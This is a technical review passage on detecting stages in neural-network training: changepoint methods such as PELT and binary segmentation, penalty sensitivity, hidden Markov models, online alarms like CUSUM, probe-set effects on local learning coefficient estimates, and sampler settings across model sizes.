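A sliding-window method compares the data on either side of each point and reports the peaks of the difference. With w checkpoints on each side, splitting the window at a change of size D reduces the squared error by D²w/2. For 200 checkpoints and a change as large as the noise, w must be at least 22 to exceed the BIC penalty. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024) point out in *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* that a window can be too small to detect a change or so large that it contains several, and that the best size may vary along the curve.

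Binary segmentation finds the best single split of the whole curve, then splits each part in the same way until no split improves the fit by more than the penalty. It never revisits an earlier split, so a badly placed first boundary stays in the final result.

PELT (pruned exact linear time) finds the division with the lowest total cost. Let F(t) be the lowest cost of dividing the first t observations, and C(s, t) the squared error of a single segment from s + 1 to t. If the last boundary comes after observation s, the rest of the problem is to divide the first s observations as well as possible. Therefore

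F(t) = min over s of [ F(s) + C(s, t) + β ]

with F(0) = 0, which charges one extra β to every division and so doesn't affect the choice. Killick, Eckley and Fearnhead made this search fast in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). If F(s) + C(s, t) is at least F(t), a last boundary after s can never beat one after t for any longer series, so the algorithm discards s for good. The answer remains exact because splitting a segment never increases its squared error. A model with 154 checkpoints has only about 12,000 possible segments, so a computer could check them all anyway. What PELT offers there is exactness, and the result is exact only for the penalty and the type of change the researcher chose.

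Many implementations also require a minimum segment length. *The Ignition Index* sets this minimum at three checkpoints, and most of its checkpoints are about twice as far into training as the one before, so each boundary must be at least about eight times as far into training as the previous one. After the boundary at step 256, the method could not have reported another change until step 2,000, even if one had occurred at step 512 or 1,000.

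Standard implementations also treat observations as evenly spaced. Pythia's full schedule doubles the step between checkpoints at first and then switches to fixed gaps, so a statistic that grew in proportion to the logarithm of the training step would rise by about the same amount between checkpoints until step 2,000 and by less and less afterwards. An algorithm that looks for changes in slope could report a boundary near step 2,000 because of the schedule alone, and that is close to when induction heads form. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* also uses irregular checkpoints, at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. Passing the logarithm of the step to an algorithm that accepts uneven spacing, such as cpop, would remove this artefact.

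### Flat segments on a sloping curve

LLC curves mostly rise and fall gradually, but the detector assumes flat stages. Suppose a curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over n checkpoints, so it has no stages. If the detector cuts it into k equal pieces, the remaining squared error is about n/(12k²). Balancing this error against the penalty gives roughly the following numbers.

| Checkpoints | Noise σ | BIC penalty | Boundaries reported |
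|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.954 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.106 | 6 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.0095 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 12 |

All the boundaries are false, even though the penalty in every row is correct for the noise. More accurate estimates and denser checkpoints make the problem worse, because they make it easier to detect that a flat segment doesn't fit.

Fearnhead and Grose's package fits connected straight lines instead and adds a penalty of β for each change in slope. It also accepts unevenly spaced observations and noise that varies along the curve. Ideally, it would detect no changepoints on the straight rise.

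Binary segmentation can misplace changepoints in this kind of fit. In *Change-in-velocity detection in multidimensional data*, Do, Do and colleagues (2025) simulated a particle that moves for 10 seconds, rests for 10 and then moves back for 10. The first split fell between the two true changes, and later splits could not remove it. An LLC curve that rises, levels off and falls has the same shape as the particle's path. Ordinary PELT doesn't work either, because the lines must meet and so the fit of each segment depends on its neighbours. Taking differences between neighbouring values turns changes in slope into changes in level, but it discards much of the information about where the changes are.

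Methods that fit only connected lines can work poorly when the curve jumps. In one simulated example from *GRACE* (Grantham, 2026), such a method reported ten boundaries where there were six, because it used extra steep segments to approximate the jumps. Grantham's method, which allows several kinds of change and can apply a different penalty to each, found all six, four at the exact observation and two within one observation. However, it has more penalties to set, and each can become miscalibrated on a new model.

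### Trying every penalty

Haynes and colleagues avoid choosing a single penalty by finding the best division for every penalty in a range. Their method relies on a simple relationship. If Qₘ is the lowest squared error possible with m boundaries, the total cost is Qₘ + mβ, apart from a constant, which is a straight line in β. The detector reports whichever m has the lowest line. Two lines, for m₀ and a smaller m₁, cross at

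β = (Q for m₁ − Q for m₀) / (m₀ − m₁)

The method runs PELT at both ends of the range. If the two runs give the same number of boundaries, every penalty in between does too. If the numbers differ by more than one, it runs PELT again at the penalty where the lines cross and repeats this on both sides. In one of the paper's examples, the penalties from 5.5 to 11 fell into six intervals, each with a different best number of boundaries. Penalties between 8.2 and 9.2 gave eight boundaries, and a penalty of 10 gave seven. Some numbers of boundaries, such as 9 and 11, were not the best choice at any penalty.

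The number of boundaries can be very sensitive to the penalty. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applied PELT to measures of how similar the agents' messages were and how much they drifted between runs. Dividing the chosen penalty by √3 raised the number of boundaries from 12 to 22 in the first series and from 5 to 17 in the second. Multiplying it by √3 reduced the number to 5 and 3, respectively. Overestimating the noise standard deviation by 32 per cent increases a BIC penalty by the same factor.

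For stage detection, the positions of the boundaries at different penalties are as informative as their number. On a straight rise, a single boundary falls in the middle. Lowering the penalty slightly adds a second, and the two fall at one third and two thirds of the way through. If the rise takes 10,000 steps, this moves the first boundary about 1,700 steps earlier, although the data have not changed. The boundary at a large, abrupt jump stays at almost the same checkpoint over a wide range of penalties. Boundaries that move as the penalty changes may therefore mean that the detector is dividing up a gradual change.

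### Default and best-tuned settings

Benchmarks on other kinds of data give some idea of how much tuning matters. In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, van den Burg and Williams (2020) collected 37 real series, such as economic statistics and sensor readings, and had five people mark the changes in each. They ran every algorithm with its default settings, then searched a grid of settings and kept the best score for each series. The grid for PELT included 101 penalties from 0.001 to 1,000. The score, F1, combines the share of reported changes that are correct with the share of true changes found, up to a maximum of 1.

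| Method | F1, default settings | F1, best settings for each series |
|---|---|---|
| PELT | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Binary segmentation | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| A version of penalised search robust to outliers | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Kernel method | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Always report no change | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With default settings, no algorithm did significantly better than always reporting no change. This baseline scores well partly because many of the series contain few changes. The best-tuned scores are an upper limit, since choosing the best settings for each series requires already knowing where its changes are.

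Binary segmentation also does well because its default allows at most five changes. *Degrees-of-freedom penalized piecewise regression* (2023) notes that most of the best performers have a hard limit of this kind, which amounts to prior knowledge that changes are rare. A limit that suits a toy model with three transitions could hide real stages in a model with ten.

Later benchmarks found similar gaps. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (Costa, Tucci and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on software speed measurements from three companies. Average F1 rose from 0.70 with default settings to 0.90 with the best settings for each series. The share of reported changes that were correct rose from 72 to 92 per cent, so tuning mostly removed false alarms. The default settings scored 0.84 on one company's data but 0.67 and 0.65 on the other two,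 so a good result on one dataset can carry over poorly to others. Series length was the best predictor of accuracy, followed by autocorrelation.

The reference answers are uncertain too. Five experts marked each series, and all five agreed on only 618 of the 5,815 changes that at least one of them marked.

Chavelli and colleagues chose one setting for each of eight datasets instead of one for each series. This is closer to what a researcher could do in practice, but they used the correct answers to choose the settings. Across 592 series, no method was best everywhere, and results still depended heavily on tuning for each dataset. None of these benchmarks consists of training curves, so they don't show how large the gap would be for stage detectors.

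### The number of states in a hidden Markov model

Another way to divide training into stages is to fit a hidden Markov model, as van der Wal and colleagues did with Pythia. In this model, each hidden state produces measurements with its own average and spread, and a boundary falls wherever the state changes. Hu and colleagues introduced the approach in *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023), where they used summary statistics of the weights to compare training runs with different random seeds. The number of states has much the same role as the changepoint penalty.

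*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) fitted such models to 14 weight statistics from language-model checkpoints and varied the number of states from 1 to 20. Five states scored best on both BIC and the Akaike criterion. This agreement is informative because BIC penalises each parameter more heavily, by a factor of 2.5 with 154 observations, for example. The study then kept the five fitted states fixed while comparing different orders of the training data, so that changes in the number of states wouldn't affect the comparison.

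A stable number of states doesn't guarantee stable boundaries. If a model drifts steadily through 143,000 steps, five states would divide the run into roughly equal parts, with the first boundary near step 28,600. With six states, the first boundary would be near step 23,800.

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks trained on successive windows of changing data. It chooses the number of states by BIC, then tests how well the fitted state model predicts runs with a random seed left out of the fit. This test should catch extra states that only capture one run's noise, but it could miss states that split up a drift common to all runs. The study also fixes the order of the states and forbids returning to an earlier one, which prevents flickering but would misrepresent a network that did return.

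### Alarms during training

An online detector has to detect changes while values are still arriving. It converts each new value into a standardised input v, which measures how unusual the value is relative to normal variation. Three common rules combine these inputs over time. The constants below come from Nilotpal Kakati's *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*.

CUSUM (cumulative sum) keeps one total for increases and another for decreases:

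S⁺ ← max(0, S⁺ + v − 0.5)

S⁻ ← max(0, S⁻ − v − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when either total passes a threshold. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating.

EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) gives recent inputs more weight:

A ← 0.2v + 0.8A

and raises an alarm when A is far enough from zero in either direction.

Page–Hinkley keeps a running total without resetting it:

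M ← M + v − 0.5

The alarm comes when M has risen far enough above its lowest value so far, or fallen far enough below its highest.

These rules react differently to an error in the assumed noise. Suppose the input shifts from 0 to 1.5 and stays there. CUSUM gains 1 per checkpoint and reaches a threshold of 5 after five checkpoints. EWMA also takes five checkpoints to pass a threshold of 1. Now suppose the researcher has carried over a noise estimate that is twice too large, so the same shift appears as 0.75. CUSUM gains only 0.25 per checkpoint and needs 20 checkpoints. EWMA levels off at 0.75, so it raises an alarm only if noise pushes it past the threshold.

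This version of Page–Hinkley also depends on the length of the run. Even if every input is zero, M falls by 0.5 per checkpoint, so after 28 checkpoints it is 14 below its highest value. A threshold set on short runs would therefore produce false alarms on long ones. Kakati sets the threshold on control runs of the same length.

An alarm system can perform badly when applied unchanged to new data. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) trained classifiers to predict when an AI agent's stored memories would start to make it less accurate than having no memory. On new data, with their thresholds unchanged, the frozen classifiers had a false-alarm rate of 56.9 per cent and a detection rate of 18 per cent. The new data lacked some of the classifiers' inputs, so the thresholds may not be the only cause.

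### Encoders that lose what they learned

Kakati tested alarms on a change whose timing could be measured independently. The networks were small encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features. They learned without labels, through a simplified version of LeJEPA. This method rewards an encoder for giving similar outputs for two views of the same object, and a term called SIGReg pushes the outputs towards a normal distribution.

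A simulator generated the images from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy. The two views shared these factors and differed only in random detail. At each saved checkpoint, Kakati fitted a linear model to predict the factors from the features and scored it on separate images. Readability, the average share of variance the model explained, measured how accessible the factors were.

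In nine of ten runs with default settings, readability rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Kakati counted a run as declining if readability ended at least 0.07 below its peak, and dated the onset to the first checkpoint after the peak at which a fifth of the eventual drop had occurred. Nearly every decline affected the same combination of the three factors, while other combinations stayed readable. More flexible readouts also showed the drop. When Kakati made the shapes in the two views slightly different, no run declined.

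Signals that need no labels gave little indication of the decline. The training loss kept falling, and RankMe, a measure of how evenly features spread over different directions, kept rising, which is usually a sign of a healthy encoder. At every checkpoint after the onset, eight of eleven label-free signals were better for the declining runs than for the others. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss or highest RankMe always selected one at or after the onset, and lowered readability by a median of 0.21.

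Kakati then applied CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley to these signals and several variants in 41 runs, 28 of which declined. Two declines began too late for the scoring period, leaving 26 runs with a decline and 13 without. An alarm counted as timely if it was the first in its run and came no more than ten epochs (passes through a fixed amount of training data) before or after the decline began.

The thresholds came from eight control runs, four for each of two network designs, trained on images with a different distribution of shapes. Each threshold was 1.1 times the largest value the statistic reached in the four controls for that design. No run with that distribution ended in a decline, but some lost a good deal of readability and later recovered. If any of the controls were among them, the statistic's response to the temporary decline would have raised the threshold.

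Kakati used two calibration procedures:

- The initial procedure standardised each run by its own average and spread between epochs 30 and 60. Encoder checkpoints were ten epochs apart in this period, so for feature-based signals the estimate rested on about four values. Seven of the 26 onsets also fell within it, so the supposedly normal period sometimes included the decline.
- The control-referenced procedure compared each change in a signal with the median change in the controls at the same epoch, and divided the difference by the controls' usual variation. To set the threshold, Kakati scored each control against the other three. This procedure came after the results of the first were known.

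The best combinations of signal, rule and procedure gave a timely alarm in 9 of the 26 declines.

| Signal | Timely alarms | Alarms in runs without a decline |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 9 of 26 | 2 of 13 |
| α-ReQ, which measures how quickly the variance of the features falls across directions | 9 of 26 | 5 of 13 |
| TwoNN, an estimate of the number of dimensions the features occupy | 9 of 26 | 6 or 7 of 13 |

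RankMe reached 6, the training loss 4, and the remaining signals between 2 and 5. These figures overstate performance, because Kakati picked the best of more than 160 combinations after seeing the results. A detector that raised one alarm per run at a random checkpoint would be timely in roughly three to six declines, depending on run length.

The false alarms also indicate how well the thresholds carried over. If a new run behaved like the four controls, it would exceed all of them about one time in five, or less often with the 10 per cent margin. That would give at most two or three alarms in 13 runs. SIGReg's count is within this range, but TwoNN's is well above it, which suggests that TwoNN's normal behaviour differed between the two image distributions. This evidence is weak because each design had only four controls.

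Kakati notes that the result comes from one image generator, small encoders and a simplified training method, and that readability measures only what the readouts can recover. The audit covered three standard rules with thresholds from another distribution, so their failure doesn't show that the decline is undetectable from these signals.

An accidental result shows that the features did contain a usable warning. Like RankMe, LiDAR measures effective rank, but it works on groups of images. It measures how evenly the differences between groups spread across feature directions, after allowing for variation within each group. Each group normally contains views of the same object, as in training. In the first evaluation, Kakati mistakenly used groups whose images had the same energy but newly drawn shapes.

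With these groups, control-referenced CUSUM and EWMA detected 23 to 25 of the 26 declines in time, with at most one false alarm in the 13 other runs. With ordinary groups, the same rules detected at most one decline. This difference also appeared with a second set of images and with three values of a small constant in LiDAR's formula.

Redrawing the shapes left energy as the main difference between groups, so LiDAR's largest direction followed energy. As the encoder lost energy information, this direction weakened, the remaining variation looked more even, and LiDAR rose. Adding noise to the energy direction of healthy encoders' features also triggered alarms in 12 to 14 of 21 runs under the initial CUSUM procedure, while noise along the shape direction triggered none. A real training run couldn't normally use this version of LiDAR, because building the groups requires knowing which factors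 to vary and which to hold fixed. A researcher who treated LiDAR as a quality score would have misread its rise as an improvement.

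## The choice of inputs on which the model is measured

With the same encoders and alarm rules, LiDAR detected nearly every decline when the images were grouped one way and almost none when they were grouped another way. Most detectors similarly depend on their probe set, the inputs on which they compute the statistic at every checkpoint. Changing the probe set alone can change which transition a detector finds. Statistics of the weights alone, such as those in the hidden Markov models of van der Wal and colleagues, need no inputs.

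### Early and late items

Suppose a model learns some test items at step 1,000 and the rest at step 3,000, and a detector places the stage boundary where accuracy passes one half. If 51 per cent of the items are early ones, accuracy jumps to 0.51 at step 1,000, and the boundary falls there. If 49 per cent are early ones, accuracy stays at 0.49 until step 3,000, and the boundary falls there instead. Replacing two items in a hundred moves the boundary by 2,000 steps, although the model hasn't changed.

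Gradual learning makes the jump less abrupt but doesn't remove it. If accuracy on each group rises along a logistic curve, from 10 to 90 per cent in about 440 steps, the boundary moves as follows.

| Share of early items | Step at which accuracy passes one half |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1,022 |
| 60% | 1,161 |
| 51% | 1,391 |
| 50% | 2,000 |
| 49% | 2,609 |
| 40% | 2,839 |
| 10% | 2,978 |

With equal shares, the boundary falls at step 2,000, when the model is learning almost nothing.

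Chance alone can change which items are in the majority in a small probe set. If 55 per cent of a large pool are early items, they have about a 13 per cent chance of being the minority in a random set of 100. For a set of 1,000, the chance is below one in a thousand.

A changepoint algorithm would probably find both jumps here, because they are almost equally large. It would be more likely to miss a jump from a rare kind of item. The height of a jump equals the group's share of the probe set, and placing a boundary there reduces the squared error in proportion to the square of that height. For a group that makes up a tenth of the set, the reduction is therefore only a hundredth of what it would be if the set contained only that group, and it may be smaller than the changepoint penalty. Separate curves for each group avoid this problem, but only if the researcher knows what the groups are.

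### Token positions and sequence lengths

Hoogland and colleagues measure in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions, by subtracting the loss at the 50th token from the loss at the 500th. They average this score over 100,000 validation sequences. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. The method follows earlier work on induction heads by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, so the two positions are a convention and are not based on this model, which reads up to 1,024 tokens.

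The choice of token positions matters if a model learns to use more distant context as it trains. Suppose it first learns to reuse phrases from up to 30 tokens back, and later from hundreds of tokens back. The first ability lowers the loss at tokens 50 and 500 about equally, so the score barely changes. The second lowers the loss more at token 500, so the score falls. Comparing tokens 5 and 50 instead would show when the model learned the first ability.

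The team tested whether the model used position information at 13 positions between token 1 and token 1,000. None showed a clear effect before about step 900, so that timing doesn't depend on which token they chose. With the losses at all 13 positions, they could also calculate the in-context learning score for other pairs of positions without running the model again.

The score for common token sequences depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The model has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, cut down from the roughly 50,000 of GPT-2, an older language model. Many words that are single tokens for GPT-2 are short sequences here, such as "L/in/ux". For each length, the team used the first 1,000 such sequences in GPT-2's vocabulary as the probe set. They divided the ordinary validation loss at the same position by the loss on each sequence's last token, so that a general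 improvement in using context wouldn't count. With GPT-2's full tokenizer, each of these sequences would be a single token, so the score can't be applied unchanged to a model that uses it.

The team used artificial text to score attention heads. For previous-token heads, they generated 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens and measured the attention from the last token to the one before it. For induction heads, they used 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens in which one token appears twice, once in each half, and measured the attention from the second occurrence to the first. The two occurrences are about 64 tokens apart on average.

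Sequence length alone can move a boundary in such a score. A head turns raw scores into attention with the softmax function, which makes the positions share a total of 1. If the correct token's raw score exceeds all the others by s, its share in a sequence of L tokens is

eˢ / (eˢ + L − 1)

which passes one half when s = ln(L − 1). That is 2.7 for 16 tokens, 4.1 for 64 and 6.9 for 1,024. If training raises s by one unit every 1,000 steps, the same head passes the threshold at step 2,700, 4,100 or 6,900, depending on the length of the test sequences.

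Measuring on random tokens prevents a head from scoring well by recognising familiar phrases, but it may miss a head that matches repeated tokens mainly in some kinds of real text.

A model can improve on one probe set while getting worse on another. After step 40,000, the regression transformer's predictions on typical sequences kept improving, but its in-context learning got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. A detector that looks for the best performance would place a boundary near step 40,000 for the unusual sequences but not for the typical ones.

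### The same weights on different data

An LLC estimate uses data twice, for the gradients that steer the random walk and for the losses it averages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* defines a data-refined LLC by replacing the training data in both places while keeping the checkpoint the same. If V′(δ) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss on the new data exceeds the checkpoint's by less than δ, then

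λ′ = −log₂[ V′(δ/2) / V′(δ) ] as δ shrinks to zero.

For the loss w², halving δ shortens the interval by a factor of √2, which gives 1/2, the same value as the ordinary definition.

Whether a boundary appears can depend on the data, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the loss on mixed text is w₁² + w₂², but predicting code doesn't require w₂, so the loss on code is w₁². The LLC is 1 on mixed text and 1/2 on code. If the model starts to use w₂ at step 5,000, the LLC on mixed text rises at that step while the LLC on code stays flat.

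The team applied the idea to the attention heads of the two-layer language model. They let only one head's weights vary at a time and compared estimates on the Pile with estimates on code from GitHub. They expected code to give higher values for induction heads, because code repeats variable names and syntax. They expected lower values for multigram heads, which memorise common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. Both expectations were correct. The two induction heads had almost identical LLCs on the Pile at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher value on code. When the team disabled that head, the predictions that worsened most involved more punctuation and special characters than those that depended on the other head.

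A second comparison took its data distribution from a one-layer transformer, so the data contained only patterns simple enough for one layer to predict. The heads' LLCs on these data and on the Pile were similar early in training and began to diverge around LM3. On the one-layer data, the LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads started to fall during LM3, while those of the second-layer heads rose. The second-layer LLCs began to fall only in LM5, and less steeply. A plateau rule could therefore place a boundary thousands of steps later for one group of heads than for the other.

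The team interprets the early fall as first-layer heads ceasing to handle simple sequences so that they can pass information to the second layer. Other experiments support this. At step 8,500, one of these heads mattered for a different set of sequences than at the end of training, when it helped match brackets. The team also interfered with what the first-layer multigram heads pass to a bracket-matching head in the second layer. This raised the loss on nested brackets from around the time the team had predicted. It also raised the loss on brackets without nesting during LM4, but that effect was small by the end of LM5. A detector using the simpler brackets might therefore register a lasting change as a temporary one.

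Measuring a model on new data also brings back the problem of checkpoints that aren't at a local minimum of the loss, which the definition requires. Training on the Pile doesn't minimise the loss on code, so even a fully trained model may have a substantial gradient on code. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, for example, a squared gradient norm of 1 lowers the estimate by 3, according to the linear formula −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. This gradient may account for part of the difference between the estimates on two probe sets, and measuring it on each set would show how much.

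### A maze agent tested in one corner

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* offers a cleaner test of a changed probe set, because its stages are known from the agent's behaviour. The agent is a mouse that moves through an 11 × 11 grid to reach a piece of cheese. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and at a random place in the others. Training usually went through three phases:

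1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top-left corner and passes through the cheese on the way if it can.
3. It goes straight to the cheese.

With the same mixture of cheese positions as in training, the average LLC estimates were 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases. The team then estimated the LLC using only the 120 of 14,520 possible states in which the cheese is in the corner. In these states, going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same thing, so regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, is zero in both the second and third phases. A detector based on regret in these states would therefore miss the transition between those phases.

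The LLC often still showed the transition, as a spike or a sudden change of slope. This is probably because the network uses many of the same weights wherever the cheese is. When training reorganises these weights to handle other positions, the effects of small changes to them can also shift in the corner states, even if the mouse's moves there stay equally good.

The signal was much less reliable than with the training mixture, because the estimates varied far more both within phases and between runs. The slope problem doesn't obviously explain this, since a policy with zero regret in the corner states is already at a minimum for them. The team suggests better sampler settings might reduce the variation. Settings that suit one probe set may therefore need retuning for another, even on the same model.

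### Susceptibilities

Instead of replacing the data completely, a researcher can shift them slightly and measure how a sampled quantity responds. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility. Let φ be the sampled quantity, for example the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights vary. Mix a small share h of probe data, with loss L′, into the training data, with loss L. The loss becomes L + h(L′ − L), and the average of φ over the draws changes at the rate

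−nβ · Cov(φ, L′ − L)

Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility,

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

The covariance is estimated from samples drawn using the original data, so the same random walks work for every probe set, whereas a data-refined LLC needs new walks for each one. If the probe data have the same distribution as the training data, L′ equals L and the susceptibility is zero.

Baker and colleagues used shares of 10 per cent. With a shift this small, it is more plausible that the checkpoint is still close to a minimum than it would be if a model trained on the Pile were measured entirely on code.

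Their probe sets were mostly subsets of the Pile, including code, patents, court opinions, medical papers, mathematics problems and company emails. They took the first 100,000 rows of each. They left out copyrighted subsets and several that were too small, so availability determined much of the list. They judged the collection by whether responses to it varied enough across heads. This is a sensible test for finding structure, but it doesn't show that the collection covers every transition.

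They also warn against comparing the size of susceptibilities across probe sets, because a dataset further from the training data tends to give larger values. A threshold tuned on patents therefore has no clear meaning on emails, which restricts the choice of boundary rule.

An average over a whole dataset can also hide large opposing contributions. For one first-layer head, Baker and colleagues added up the susceptibilities of about 163,000 tokens of code. The positive values came to 171,561 and the negative ones to −145,342, leaving 26,219. Removing about 15 per cent of the positive total would reverse the sign of the average. Even the values for a single token can differ in sign. For the same head on scientific papers, "to" had positive values as an ordinary word and negative values as part of a typesetting command.

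*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) followed the same language model through training but grouped tokens by type instead of by source. Average susceptibilities for spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, started falling around step 1,000. Those for induction patterns, in which an uncommon pair of tokens appears a second time, started rising slowly around step 2,000 and then rapidly some time before step 10,000. Both groups were measured with the same checkpoints and sampler settings, so the difference in timing comes from the choice of tokens.

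The choice of dataset affects how much weight early and late items get in an average. In the samples of Baker and colleagues, spaces made up about 26 per cent of the tokens in code but only 10 per cent in posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, so an average over code gives more weight to the early change in spacing tokens. The share of spaces also depends on the tokenizer, because the one used here often makes a space a separate token, while others attach it to the following word.

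Wang and colleagues also compare several ways of dating the induction circuit. The attention score on random sequences and the in-context learning score change mostly during LM4, after step 8,500. A measure of how strongly the heads' weights connect rises gradually from about step 2,000, and its slope changes near step 8,500. The susceptibilities for induction patterns also start to change early. These methods differ in their statistics as well as their inputs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the probe set. Still, the circuit's formation could be dated to step 2,000 or step 8,500, depending on the method.

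### Small, easy and difficult probe sets

Accuracy measured on N independent items has a standard error of at most 0.5/√N, which is 0.05 for 100 items and 0.005 for 10,000. If accuracy rises from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps, an error of 0.05 moves a threshold crossing by about 50 steps.

Drawing new items at every checkpoint makes this error vary between checkpoints, which can produce false boundaries. Using the same items gives a smoother curve, but any peculiarity of those items affects every checkpoint, as shared random seeds do in LLC estimation. Hoogland and colleagues kept their artificial sequences fixed. A researcher can estimate the remaining uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the items with replacement and finding the boundary each time. This requires no further runs of the model if the results for each item were saved.

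More items don't help much if nearly all of them are too easy or too difficult. Suppose a model's ability a grows steadily by one unit per 1,000 steps, and it answers an item of difficulty d correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). Between steps 4,000 and 5,000, its scores change as follows.

| Item difficulty | Accuracy at step 4,000 | Accuracy at step 5,000 | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
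| 0 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.01 |
| 4.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.99 |

Ability grows equally in all three rows, but accuracy changes noticeably only on the medium-difficulty items, because it is already near its ceiling on the easy items and near its floor on the difficult ones. Loss, here minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, still falls noticeably on the difficult items. It barely changes on the easy ones, where the model has almost nothing left to gain.

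Floors and ceilings in accuracy can also create a stage. In this example, ability grows at a constant rate, yet accuracy on items of difficulty 4.5 stays low at first, rises mainly between steps 2,300 and 6,700, and then levels off. The midpoint of the rise is at step 4,500, but for items of difficulty 7 it would be at step 7,000. A detector would find a transition in both cases, but its timing would reflect only the difficulty of the items.

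The sampler can run into a similar limit. In the maze study, regret has a maximum, so once the random walk has moved far enough to ruin the policy, further damage hardly changes the measurement. Cross-entropy, the usual loss of a language model, has no upper limit and still provides information there.

Scores on probe sets written for toy tasks are especially likely to reach a ceiling. Random sequences with one repeated token can show when induction heads form. If a larger model forms them in the first few per cent of training, its score may stay nearly flat for the rest of the run. That flat curve would be weak evidence that development had stopped, because the sequences test little besides induction.

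### Keeping or adapting the probe set

A fixed probe set makes comparisons easier to interpret, because any difference between two models' curves can't come from the inputs. The maze study gives this reason for using one loss function to estimate the LLC of differently trained agents. Baker and colleagues likewise included a second collection of GitHub code only for consistency with earlier work on the same model.

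A set of items adapted to the model can reveal changes that a fixed set misses. In the example above, replacing items of difficulty 0 with items of difficulty 4.5 makes the change in accuracy about 20 times larger. But adapting the items can also create an apparent transition. If the items chosen for each model are ones it learns halfway through training, every model will show a transition at that point, even if ability grows steadily in all of them.

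Using both a fixed probe set and an adapted one is therefore safer than relying on either. The fixed set can support comparisons between models, while the adapted set can reveal changes outside the fixed set's range. A researcher could test how much a boundary depends on the inputs by changing only the probe set, keeping the checkpoints, sampler settings and boundary rule the same, and comparing the resulting boundary steps. The curves by token type are the closest to such a comparison here, but they give approximate starting points instead of boundaries from a fixed rule. For behavioural scores, the test takes little extra compute, because results saved once for each item and checkpoint can be reused to calculate the boundary for any subset of items.

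## Carrying settings to larger models and other data

Tuning a sampler means running it many times, and on a large model even one run takes a lot of compute. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) spent about 2,000 GPU-hours drawing samples around one checkpoint of a nine-billion-parameter model and evaluating its loss on them. Reusing settings from a smaller model, or tuning on a few checkpoints and applying the result to the others, would take less compute. However, the same value of most settings has a different effect on a larger model, and for some settings the effect changes even during a single training run.

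### Published settings by model size

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) sampled weights near those of six Pythia models to compute susceptibilities, which measure how a model responds to small shifts in the data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did the same for a reward model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained to score answers by how much people would prefer them. Both teams sampled only trained models, so neither tested its settings across training. The other rows in the table below come from studies that followed models through training.

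| Model | Sampler | ε | nβ | γ | Allowed spread, 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model | Plain | 0.003 | 21.7 | 300 | 0.058 |
| Two-layer language model, 3.4 million parameters | Plain | 0.001 | 21.7 | 100 or 200 | 0.10 or 0.07 |
| Regression transformer, 2.65 million | Plain | 0.00005 | 30 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Pythia, 14 to 160 million | Preconditioned | 0.00001 | 3 | 300 | 0.058 |
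| Pythia, 410 million and 1.4 billion | Preconditioned | 0.00001 | 10 | 300 | 0.058 |
| Pythia, 1 billion, one attention head | Plain | 0.000025 | 1.77 | 0.012 | 9.1 |
| Pythia, 1 billion, whole model | Plain | 0.000005 | 1.77 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 reward model, 9 billion | Preconditioned | 0.0000001 | 300 | 50,000 | 0.0045 |

(The two-layer language model has two values of γ because its paper gives both.)

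The step sizes fall by a factor of 30,000 from the first row to the last, but this partly reflects a change of sampler. The preconditioned rows use RMSPropSGLD, whose step size for each weight is

ε / (√v + c)

where v is again the running average of squared gradients and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The localization strength γ and inverse temperature nβ mean the same in both samplers, because the individual step size multiplies the pull and the gradient alike and sets the variance of the noise. The step size ε does not.

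For the Gemma model, c was 0.1. If the gradient of the whole network has length 10, its typical size for each of nine billion weights is about 0.0001, far below c. The step size is then close to ε/0.1, or 0.000001, for nearly every weight, so the sampler hardly adapts and behaves like plain SGLD with ten times the printed ε. Its first steps are much smaller because the published formula starts v at 1 and then applies a correction that makes √v about 10 at the first step. The step size therefore grows roughly a hundredfold over the first thousand steps, whatever the gradients are. Anyone who copied ε = 0.0000001 into plain SGLD would get a walk ten times slower than the original in the long run. Gordon and colleagues' list of settings does not include c, so the list alone isn't enough to convert their step size.

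### Why a fixed step size fails

In a direction with curvature μ, each step of plain SGLD multiplies the distance from the minimum by

1 − (ε/2)(nβμ + γ)

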